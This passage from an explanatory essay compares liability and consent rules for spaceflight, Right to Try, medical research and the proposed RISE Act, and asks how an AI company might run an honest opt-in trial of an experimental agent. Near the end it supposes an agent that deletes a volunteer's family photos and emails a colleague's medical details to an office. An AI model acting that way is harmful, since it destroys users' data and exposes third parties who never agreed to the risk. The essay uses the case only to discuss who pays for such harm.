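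The distinction is less clear than the two sets of rules suggest. Congress restricted the FAA so that companies could learn from early flights, and the passengers on those flights help them learn. By the research rule's reasoning, those passengers have a fair claim to keep their rights too.

Keeping the right to sue doesn't guarantee compensation, however. American rules do not generally require sponsors to pay for injuries that nobody carelessly caused.

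### The RISE Act

The AI proposal closest to these laws is the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors its AI product makes while a licensed professional is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to

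1. publish a model card, a technical document covering the product's training data, test results, limits and safeguards,
2. publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden system prompt, and
3. give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and suitable uses.

The developer could withhold trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It could still be sued for recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, and for any harm outside professional use. The bill would override state law on the claims it covers, so its immunity would be wider than an ordinary waiver's in states where gross negligence is less serious than recklessness.

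The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) denies that the RISE Act gives AI "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals remain responsible for their advice. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield with a transparency mandate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had advised Lummis's office, tentatively supported the bill but disliked that a company could keep its specifications secret by accepting liability. Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, thought the bill timely but too favourable to developers because it left professionals with most of the risk.

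Ekbia's criticism could be extended to clients, who would bear some of the risk. Suppose a hospital doctor uses an AI tool that miscalculates a child's dose, and no careful doctor would have caught the error. The family has no malpractice claim because the doctor was not negligent. They cannot sue the developer either, because it published its documents and was careless but not reckless. The family gets no compensation, even though they never received the disclosure that earned the developer its protection. The RISE Act would go further than the learned intermediary rule for drugs, because it would also defeat claims about design.

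The updating rule has a similar gap. A developer would have 30 days to revise its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it found the dosing fault on 1 March and the child was hurt on 20 March, the deadline would not have passed, so the developer could not lose its immunity for missing it. To overcome the immunity, the family would have to show that the delay was reckless or that the developer had failed one of the bill's other conditions.

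AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction. The bill will expire with the current Congress, as will the AI LEAD Act, which would move the law in the opposite direction. Lummis is not running for re-election, and no direct successor to the bill seems to have appeared in 2026.

| Regime | What the person at risk must learn | Claims that survive | Who checks safety first |
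|---|---|---|---|
| Private spaceflight | Known hazards, the existence of unknown ones, accident records and the lack of certification | Wilful misconduct, under the federal waiver | The FAA, mainly for people on the ground |
| Right to Try | The Act does not specify | Gross negligence or worse by doctors and pharmacists, but probably nothing against manufacturers | Researchers in a Phase 1 trial, but nobody for the individual patient |
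| Medical research | Foreseeable risks, alternatives and any provision for injuries | All, including negligence | A review board, and usually the FDA for new drugs |
| RISE Act (proposed) | Nothing, since the documents are for professionals and the public | Recklessness or worse by the developer, and malpractice by the professional | Nobody, beyond the professional's own judgement |

### Could an AI company copy any of this?

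Ordinary chatbot users are in a very different position from passengers on private rockets. Space tourists are few, and they usually decide months ahead to do something they know is dangerous. Chatbots have vastly more users. Many only want help with an everyday problem, and some are children. The FAA recommends that nobody under 18 fly in space, even with a parent's permission. Unlike space tourists, chatbot users get no accident figures and have nobody to question about the risks.

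General-purpose chatbots also lack the independent review that protects research subjects. A company can hire outside testers, but they normally can't stop a release. The company's terms still try to remove its liability for negligence. This is the worst part of the spaceflight regime, and chatbot users face it without the disclosure that is supposed to justify it.

An opt-in trial of an experimental agent could come much closer. Suppose a company invites 300 adults to let a new agent manage their files and email for a month. The company shows them how often the agent failed in testing and what went wrong, and warns that it may fail in ways nobody has seen. An engineer answers their questions, and the consent form names the version they will use. An outside panel reviews the plan first and can stop the trial.

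The company would probably have to set up that panel voluntarily, because the federal research rules seldom apply to a private company testing its own software. But the reasoning behind those rules fits this trial well, since the volunteers would be finding faults for the company's benefit.

The remaining choice is whether the company keeps its duty of care. Suppose earlier tests showed that the agent sometimes deleted folders while tidying them, but the company carelessly left this out of the disclosure. A volunteer then lost her family photographs. Under a spaceflight-style waiver, she would recover nothing unless the omission was wilful. Under the research rule, she could sue for negligence. If the agent had failed in a way that careful testing would not have revealed, she would have no negligence claim under either rule. The company doesn't need a waiver to run an honest experiment, although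 without one it would still have to pay to defend weak claims.

The volunteers' consent would not cover the people they email. If the agent sent a colleague's medical details to a whole office, the colleague, like someone living under a launch path, would not have agreed to the risk. Space law at least requires a launch company to arrange, before it launches, to compensate such people for any harm. The agent's maker could buy similar insurance for the length of the trial.
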